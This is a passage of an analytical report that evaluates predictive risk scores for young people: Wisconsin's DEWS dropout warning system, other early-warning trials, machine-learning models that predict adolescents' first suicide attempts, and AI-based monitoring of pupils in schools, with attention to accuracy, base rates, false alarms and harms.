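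The design also tests only part of what DEWS did. Staff could see the score as well as the color, so a counselor may have treated pupils scoring 75 and 76 alike. Yellow pupils were also supposed to get some attention. The results apply to pupils near the cut-off, and those with much lower scores may have gained more or less. Perdomo and colleagues also checked whether adding the DEWS output to a model of graduation made it more accurate. It did not (the AUC was 0.863 with it and 0.862 without), but the model's existing inputs almost entirely determine the DEWS output, so this test could easily miss an effect.

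Perdomo and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their first preprint, from April 2023, that they found no evidence that DEWS had improved graduation rates. In the abstract of the version published in June 2025, they wrote that DEWS may have caused a single-digit percentage increase, though their analysis cannot reliably rule out no benefit. The later wording describes the estimates better. The Markup, which had seen the findings before publication, reported that DEWS "has had no effect" on the graduation of pupils it labeled high risk, a stronger claim than the data support.

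### Schools and districts instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed a score for each pupil. They trained two models on about 160,000 pupils and tested them on 40,000 others. One used all the DEWS inputs plus census and school finance data. The other used only facts about the pupil's school, year group and district, such as average test scores, spending and local incomes. They then used each model to pick out the 11% of test pupils with the lowest predicted chance of graduating.

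| The 11% each model picked | Individual and group data | Group data only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |
| Average attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Average test scores, in standard deviations below the state mean | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The group-only model picked pupils who were only slightly more likely to graduate. The researchers argue that if help raises any struggling pupil's chance by five points, the state gets the same number of extra graduates whether that chance was 61% or 68%. The group-only model needs less personal data and is easier to explain. It also helps the state find schools that need smaller classes or better buildings, which are changes that can't be made for a single pupil.

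The argument assumes that help raises every pupil's chance of graduating on time by the same number of percentage points. If a program instead prevented one in eight failures to graduate on time, it would prevent about 4.9 of the 39 expected among 100 pupils on the individual model's list, and 4.0 of the 32 expected among 100 on the group-only list. Using the individual model's list would then prevent about a fifth more failures. But pupils on the group-only list had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been easier to help. The evaluation has no data that could settle this.

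Group data predicted so well because Wisconsin's schools are segregated by race and income. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools had graduation rates near 70%, about the same as the red group's rate. Over two-thirds of their pupils were Black or Hispanic, and more than 90% qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. Together, these five schools accounted for 10% of the state's pupils who left without a diploma. Attendance at one of them therefore gives a model most of the predictive information that race and family income could add.

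In the first preprint, Perdomo and colleagues went further and called it "nearly optimal" to predict the same chance for everyone in a school. Their own figures suggest this was too strong. Adding individual data raised the AUC from about 0.80 to about 0.89, and attendance helped most. They also report that math scores varied less in 80% of schools than in the state as a whole, but this does not show how much less.

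Whether individual scores are needed depends on who uses them. A state deciding which schools should get extra counselors can rely on group data. A counselor in one of those schools who has time for 30 of 400 pupils can't choose them using a score that is the same for everyone. Group scores also miss struggling pupils in successful districts. In the test, 10% of pupils were outside the group-only model's high-risk list even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues reply that those pupils attend better-resourced schools, whose staff are more likely to have time for them.

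### What staff and pupils knew

Many educators did not know how DEWS worked. The Markup received survey answers from 80 of the state's more than 400 districts, and 38% of those used the scores. Administrators said they had received little training. Sara Croney, superintendent of the Maple district, said "they just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" The department's action guide for schools did not mention that race, sex and lunch status were inputs.

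Schools did not always use the scores to offer help. Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" program, which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. A red label for a pupil with poor test scores and many absences is weak evidence of violence, and time in a separate classroom could make the prediction more likely to come true.

Pupils learned about their scores mainly from reporters. *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (The Markup, 2023) describes the reactions of two Black pupils at Cudahy High School, near Milwaukee. Mia Townsend thought the state should use such data to improve conditions in high-risk areas instead of labeling children. Maurice Newton, who was working three jobs while earning college credits, said the words "high risk" do not motivate struggling pupils to graduate. Kennise Perry, who had attended schools in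 Milwaukee and a suburb, thought the label denied pupils a chance before they had started.

These are the views of a few pupils, but the concern is reasonable, since experiments with fictional defendants have found that labels sometimes change how adults see a teenager. A teacher who sees a red name may expect less of the pupil even if the pupil never learns of the label. If red labels had seriously discouraged pupils or their teachers, graduation rates would have been lower among pupils who got one in the test at the cut-off. The margin of error makes a net loss of more than about two percentage points unlikely, at least for pupils near the cut-off, but the label could still have hurt some pupils while extra help benefited others.

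### The pause and the system's status in 2026

At first, the department defended DEWS. Its spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, told The Markup that the analysis was not racist but was "math that reflects our systems". In May 2023 the department told PBS Wisconsin that DEWS used the past to predict the future in order to change course in the present.

Civil rights lawyers also objected to the system's use of race. *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023) quotes Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. Woelfel explained that American governments may treat people differently by race only when this is "narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. Preventing dropout is a compelling interest, but it cannot justify using race in a system that doesn't prevent dropout. Switching to group data would not automatically remove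 the problem, because the group-only model that Perdomo and colleagues tested included the share of non-White pupils.

On October 12, 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction removed the scores from its dashboards. In a letter to districts, it called this a pause to explore data tools that meet the current needs of schools and pupils, and did not mention accuracy or race. In August 2026, the department still reported on its website that the scores were unavailable and that it was evaluating the system's future. Schools are meant to use local data in the meantime.

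The state's graduation rate rose for the fourth year in a row in 2024–25, reaching a record, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Wisconsin's on-time graduation rates climb to record high* (2026). The rise began before the pause, and many other things changed as schools recovered from the pandemic, so the trend does not show whether DEWS had been helping.

### A randomized trial and a study in Montana

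Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, provide clearer evidence from a randomized trial of the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS), which combines risk indicators with a seven-step process for choosing and following up help. They randomly assigned 37 high schools in three Midwestern states to start using it and 36 to carry on as usual for a year. The trial covered 37,671 pupils in their first or second year of high school.

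| After one year | EWIMS schools | Other schools | Larger than chance would explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of school | 10% | 14% | yes |
| Failed a course | 21% | 26% | yes |
| Grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% | no |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% | no |
| Too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% | no |

These are real gains for a single year, especially as nearly all the schools carried out little of the process. But the trial did not measure graduation, and the closest measure to it, the share of pupils with too few credits, did not change. Absence and failed courses predict dropout, but reducing them may not prevent it. For example, a pupil who misses school because of trouble at home may still drop out because of that trouble, even if their attendance improves.

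It is also unclear why EWIMS worked. Schools using it did not review data more often than the other schools or offer more kinds of help. They may have given the same help to pupils who needed it more, or the new teams that monitored at-risk pupils may have led staff to pay closer attention to attendance.

*Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention* (Clausen, Stoddard and Hill, 2026) examined a system more like Wisconsin's and did measure graduation. The free state tool uses attendance, behavior, grades, credits and changes of school, but not race or income. Schools upload data when they choose to, and the model flags pupils whose predicted chance of dropping out is at least 15%. In schools that used the tool intensively, graduation improved relative to schools that did not use it and to pupils in the same schools whom it had not scored.

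The result is encouraging, but the schools chose whether to use the tool. Clausen and colleagues found that schools used it more intensively where leaders had a clear vision and put more emphasis on staff training and relationships with pupils. Such schools might have improved without it. Clausen also works for the state agency that runs the system.

### Why accurate scores may not help

A school gains from a score only if it changes who gets help and the help works. For a fixed number of places in a program, the benefit is

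extra graduates = places × (average gain for pupils chosen with the score − average gain for pupils chosen without it)

If teachers would have chosen the same pupils without the score, the two averages are equal and the score adds nothing. This may be common in Wisconsin's small rural districts, where teachers know their pupils personally and log on to DEWS less often. If the program does not work, both averages are zero, no matter how accurate the score is.

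Suppose a school has 100 places in a mentoring program. If staff chose the pupils without a score, 25% of those chosen would not graduate on time without mentoring. The rate would be 32% for pupils on the group-only list and 39% for those on the individual list, as in Wisconsin. The table shows how many more pupils would graduate on time if the program prevented none, one in five or two in five of these failures.

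| How pupils are chosen | None prevented | One in five | Two in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff judgment | 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Group data only | 0 | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| Individual and group data | 0 | 7.8 | 15.6 |

If a program prevents one failure in five, replacing staff judgment with the best score adds 2.8 graduates. Doubling the program's effect while staff still choose the pupils adds five. Supporters of early warning systems think poor targeting is one reason many dropout programs have had disappointing results, and a score would add more graduates if staff chose pupils much less accurately than this example assumes. Perdomo and colleagues think that identifying pupils is the easy part and that too few programs reliably change lives.

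The pupils at highest risk may not be the ones whom a program helps most. A mentor might help a pupil who has just started skipping school, but not one who has already missed half the year. To rank pupils by how much they would gain, developers need to know which help each pupil got and what happened to similar pupils who did not get it. Wisconsin never collected those data. When a program has more applicants than places, a school could collect them by assigning places by lottery among the pupils who qualify.

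Effective help also makes a score look less accurate. If 70 of 100 pupils labeled red would graduate without help, and a program kept half of the other 30 from dropping out, 85 would graduate. An analyst who counted only graduates would conclude that 85% of the red labels were false alarms, up from 70%, even though the system was working as the state intended.

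## Predicting a first suicide attempt in adolescence

Clinicians who treat children with suicidal thoughts have much the same problem as Wisconsin's school counselors. They can't give intensive help to everyone, and most of these children will never attempt suicide. In September 2026 Orygen, an Australian institute for youth mental health, announced an AI model meant to find the ones at highest risk. Orygen's announcement, *New AI model can predict children at highest risk* (2026), says the model accurately predicts which children are most likely to make a first attempt during adolescence, but the figures in the research paper support a weaker claim.

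### How the researchers built and tested the model

Nguyen, Dwyer and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction of First Suicide Attempts in Early Adolescence*, used data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which has followed 11,864 American children since they were 9 or 10. They selected 660 who had experienced suicidal thoughts but had never attempted suicide. Over the next four years, 83 of them (12.6%) reported a first attempt.

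The researchers started with 187 facts about each child, including family background, symptoms, cognitive test scores and brain scans. They trained the model on children from 14 of the study's 21 sites, about 70% of the sample, and tested it on children from the other seven. The scans did not improve the predictions, so the researchers left them out of the final model. The most useful inputs included being a girl, earlier self-harm, anxiety, impulsivity, the severity of the suicidal thoughts, parental income and past treatment.

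At the seven test sites, the model's AUC was 0.75, with an uncertainty range of 0.68 to 0.83. Sensitivity was 65% and specificity was 69%. The model was well calibrated, as predicted and actual rates differed by about three percentage points on average.

However, the test was small. If attempts were spread evenly, the seven sites had about 200 of the children and 25 of the attempts. The paper's margin of error for sensitivity is 61% to 75%, but an ordinary calculation for 25 attempts gives 46% to 84%. Nguyen and colleagues also report no bias by race or sex, but with so few attempts in each group, only a very large gap would have shown up, as with the smaller groups in the Catalan records.

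### What the flags would mean for 1,000 children

The table applies the model's sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 children like those in the study.

| | First attempt within four years | No attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 82 | 271 | 353 |
| Not flagged | 44 | 603 | 647 |
| Total | 126 | 874 | 1,000 |

About 23% of flagged children attempt suicide, which matches the positive predictive value (PPV) the paper reports. Flagged children are more than three times as likely as the others to make an attempt, so the score helps predict attempts. But it misses about a third of the children who attempt suicide.

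Some of the 271 children counted as false alarms may attempt suicide after the four years end. Josh Nguyen, the lead researcher, says in Orygen's announcement that about a third of people with suicidal thoughts go on to make an attempt. If that is true of these children, another 207 of the 1,000 will make a first attempt after the four years. Even if the model flags them no more often than children who never make an attempt, 64 of them are among the false alarms, and the share of flagged children who eventually make an attempt rises to 41%. But the one-third figure is for people with suicidal thoughts in general and may not apply to children who report them at nine.

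These 1,000 children are also not typical of their age group, because all of them have had suicidal thoughts. The 660 in the study were 5.6% of the ABCD children, so a health service might have to question up to 18,000 children to find 1,000 like them.

In *Predicting the First Onset of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors in Adolescents*, the same team (Nguyen, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) used data from 7,503 ABCD participants to predict which children would develop suicidal thoughts or behavior for the first time. The model had an AUC of 0.73 for telling these children from healthy children, but only 0.64 for telling them from children with some other mental disorder. Clinics mostly see children with a disorder, so the lower figure is the better guide to how the model would do there.

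### Whether it would work for children today

Testing at separate sites shows that the first-attempt model works in towns it was not trained on. But all 21 sites belong to one study, with the same questions and the same birth years. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the model in any other country, including Australia, or on children born later.

That gap matters because suicide among young adolescents has become more common. Williams (2026), in *Girls' suicide rate among ages 10 to 14 soars, study finds*, reports that the rate among American girls aged 10 to 14 more than quadrupled between 2007 and 2024. A steady fourfold rise over 17 years doubles the rate about every eight and a half years. Children who are 9 or 10 now are about nine years younger than the ABCD children, so if first attempts rose at the same pace, the base rate would go from 12.6% to about 25%. By the odds formula used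 for the Chicago models, a child with a predicted chance of 20% would then have an actual chance of 37%.

This is only an illustration, because deaths are far rarer than attempts and can rise for other reasons. Still, an outdated suicide model would understate the risk, the opposite of the error in Chicago, and could leave children without help they need.

### Other recent models

In *Predicting suicide attempts in a high-risk clinical cohort of adolescents using machine-learning*, Hertel, Strahm and colleagues (2026) studied 255 patients aged 12 to 17 at a German clinic in Heidelberg for young people who harm themselves or take serious risks. Half had already attempted suicide, and 38% did so in the two years after their assessment. The best model, a regression that shrinks its weights, had an AUC of 0.79, against 0.72 for ordinary logistic regression, and 67% of the patients it flagged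 went on to attempt suicide.

That is nearly three times the PPV of Orygen's model, but most of the difference comes from the base rate. With the sensitivity and specificity it had in Heidelberg (56% and 82%), the German model would have a PPV of about 31% among the ABCD children, while Orygen's would have a PPV of about 56% among the Heidelberg patients. Heidelberg's high base rate also makes a negative result less reliable, since about a quarter of the patients the German model did not flag went on to attempt suicide. Hertel and colleagues did not test the model on patients from elsewhere, and they conclude that such predictions are not yet accurate enough for clinical use.

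Researchers at Duke University used the ABCD data to predict mental illness in general. *Prediction of mental health risk in adolescents* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.84 for predicting which children would move into the highest-risk group within a year. The AUC fell to 0.75 without data on the children's current symptoms. Sleep problems were the most influential predictor, and brain scans again did not improve the predictions.

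Gim, in Duke's student newspaper, The Chronicle, describes the result as 84% accuracy in identifying adolescents at risk. That misreads the AUC, which is not the share of correct predictions. Jonathan Posner, one of the model's developers, imagines a doctor learning that a child has a 90% chance of developing an illness within a year. The doctor could trust that number only if the model were well calibrated. The team now has a $15 million federal grant to score 2,000 adolescents at rural clinics in three states and reassess them a year later. This will test the model on a new population and a later generation. Orygen's model also needs such a test.

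A model may also need replacing as a child grows up. *Age-stratified predictions of suicide attempts using machine learning* compared models for ages 12 to 13 with models for ages 16 to 17. The AUCs were 0.70 to 0.76 for the younger group and 0.77 to 0.88 for the older group. School-related factors mattered most for the younger group, while earlier suicidal behavior, psychosocial health and plans for the future mattered more for the older group.

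Other researchers think suicide risk should be predicted over periods shorter than years. Matthew Nock, a psychologist at Harvard, says that states of suicidal risk are transient for most people. His group sent short smartphone surveys, up to six a day, to more than 600 high-risk people, including patients aged 12 to 19 who had just left inpatient care. According to Harvard University's *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance*, the researchers predicted 75% of attempts in the week before they happened. The 75% is hard to judge because the announcement does not give the number of false alarms, and a system that raised an alert every week would catch every attempt. However, a clinician can tell when to act from a warning about the coming week, but not from a four-year forecast for a nine-year-old.

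### What reviews of suicide prediction conclude

The strongest evidence against using such scores for individuals is a review of 53 machine-learning studies. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and do no better than older questionnaires. In studies that followed groups of patients over time, the algorithms classed more than half of those who later harmed themselves or died by suicide as low risk. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias.

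Five of the studies that followed patients over time tested models on adolescents, and some of these studies also included young adults. The outcome was hospital-treated self-harm, and in two studies it also included suicide. The table leaves out two other studies of young people because they compared known cases with other patients, a design that tends to overstate accuracy.

| Young people scored | Number | Period | Had the outcome | Sensitivity | PPV |
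|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish mental health outpatients, 9–18 | 12,933 | 1 year | 0.6% | 84% | 1% |
| American mental health outpatients, 13–17 | 361,176 | 90 days | 1.4% | 27% | 7% |
| American emergency patients, 10–18 | 8,366 | 1 year | 0.7% | 38% | 5% |
| American hospital patients, 10–24 | 57,055 | over 1 year | 1.2% | 59% | 7% |
| American psychiatric inpatients, 12–20 | 558 | 90 days | 1.8% | 80% | 6% |

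Between 93% and 99% of the flags were wrong within the period studied, similar to the rate for sexual reoffending, which is also rare. Orygen's model does better mainly because first attempts were more common in its group. Spittal and colleagues excluded studies that relied on self-reported attempts, so their review would not have covered this model. Their criticism still applies in part, because the model misses a third of attempts and most of its flags are wrong.

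Clinical guidelines mostly take the same view. Spittal and colleagues note that they advise against using risk categories to decide which patients get care after hospital treatment for self-harm. England's guideline body, NICE, recommends that a mental health professional assess every such patient's needs. In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends asking all patients over 12 in behavioral health services about suicidal thoughts. Asking differs from scoring patients' risk because it identifies a present problem that a clinician can discuss with the patient.

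### Early help, false alarms and missed cases

The developers argue for prediction because of the harm a first attempt can do. Nguyen says that half of all suicide deaths happen at the first attempt, and that survivors are more likely to make another and to become severely ill. A service that waits for an attempt is too late for many people. Nguyen adds that clinicians can measure most of the key predictors, such as anxiety and impulsivity, in routine care and can change them. Duke University makes a similar case for its own model, arguing that the shortage of mental health specialists leaves family doctors and pediatricians to spot children at risk.

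These are good reasons to help early, but reducing a predictor such as anxiety may not prevent an attempt, just as better attendance may not prevent dropout. The evidence on treatment is mixed. Hertel and colleagues report that nearly all programs for adolescents who have already attempted suicide have not shown a significant effect. Spittal and colleagues list several approaches that reduce repeated self-harm, including cognitive behavioral therapy and safety planning, and note that clinicians can offer them without scoring anyone's risk.

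Suppose a program prevents one in five first attempts. The next table shows what happens if a service offers it to the 353 children Orygen's model flags, to 353 chosen at random, or to all 1,000 with suicidal thoughts.

| Who gets the program | Attempts prevented | Places per attempt prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 353 at random | 9 | 40 |
| 353 flagged | 16 | 22 |
| All 1,000 | 25 | 40 |

If the service has only 353 places, using the score nearly doubles the benefit compared with choosing children at random, though clinicians would probably also do better than random. If it can offer 1,000 places, using the score to turn children away would lead to nine more attempts.

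A service with very few places could raise the cut-off. Under the bell-curve model used for the Vancouver scores, a cut-off with a specificity of 95% would flag about 75 of the 1,000 children. About 31 of them (41%) would attempt suicide, but so would 95 of the children who were not flagged. Spittal and colleagues warn that a low score can be falsely reassuring. A clinic that treated those 95 children as safe could do them real harm.

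How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what follows a flag. Let *p* be a child's chance of an attempt, *L* the harm that help would on average prevent in a child who would otherwise make an attempt, and *C* the harm that the same help does to a child who would not. Helping does more good than harm on average if *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

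*C* is small for an offer of a conversation and some therapy. If *L* is 20 times as large, the threshold is about 5%. Children whom Orygen's model does not flag still have an average risk of about 7%, so a service with enough staff should make the offer to all of them as well. *C* is much larger for compulsory admission to hospital. If *L* is only twice *C*, the threshold is 33%, so a flag that is right 23% of the time does not justify admission.

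A family can refuse an offer of care, unlike detention or a police visit, but the offer can still frighten parents, put a label in the child's medical file and take up appointments that other children could have used.

### Asking children about suicide

Adults often worry that asking a child about suicide will put the idea in the child's head. *Asking Preadolescents About Suicide Is Not Associated With Increased Suicidal Thoughts* (2026) repeatedly screened preteens and found no evidence of this. The result removes one objection to screening, but it does not show that screening prevents attempts or that telling a family their child is "high risk" is harmless.

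### Monitoring software in schools

According to Newsday, thousands of American schools use software that monitors pupils' accounts and school-issued devices around the clock and alerts staff to possible signs of self-harm, bullying or violence. Orygen's model forecasts years ahead, whereas this software responds to what a pupil has just written. Its alerts are therefore less affected by how the pupil changes over time, but it can easily mistake a story or a joke for a threat.

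The best published figures on false alerts come from Lawrence, Kansas, where the school district used a product called Gaggle. An Associated Press analysis published by Fortune (2025) found that Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, and more than 200 came from homework. The companies do not publish their false alert rates, so other districts can learn theirs only by counting false alerts themselves.

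Gaggle says trained staff check flagged material before telling a school, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. If they did so in Lawrence, the two-thirds error rate is the rate after human review. But the alerts covered several kinds of problem, so the remaining third is not the software's PPV for suicide risk.

False alerts also use up the time of the people meant to help. Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district* reports that alerts overwhelmed undertrained staff soon after the system launched. In the Vancouver, Washington, school district, about 10% of pupils had an alert in a single year, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by the Associated Press and The Seattle Times republished by Value The Markets. Chele Pierce, a counselor there, sees some value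 even in false alarms because they give her a chance to meet pupils she does not yet know.

It is unknown whether the software prevents suicides. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, but EFF, a digital rights group that opposes such monitoring, notes that the company designed the measure itself. Lives saved cannot be counted from alerts alone, because we don't know what the pupils would have done without them. Value The Markets' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* cites a 2023 report by the research organization RAND that found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the report, says that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in schools with too few counselors.

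The harms are easier to document. The Vancouver records may have revealed the sexuality or gender identity of at least six pupils to school officials. The district also mistakenly released almost 3,500 sensitive documents to reporters, in files that anyone with the link could open. Fortune's article also describes police arresting children after software flagged their jokes. In those cases the alert led to punishment instead of care, so a false alarm can't be assumed to do as little harm in a school as it does in a clinic.

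Current and former pupils in Lawrence are suing their district, alleging that the monitoring was unconstitutional. Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that the district asked a judge to dismiss the case partly because it had stopped using Gaggle. The district had replaced it with a similar product from another company.
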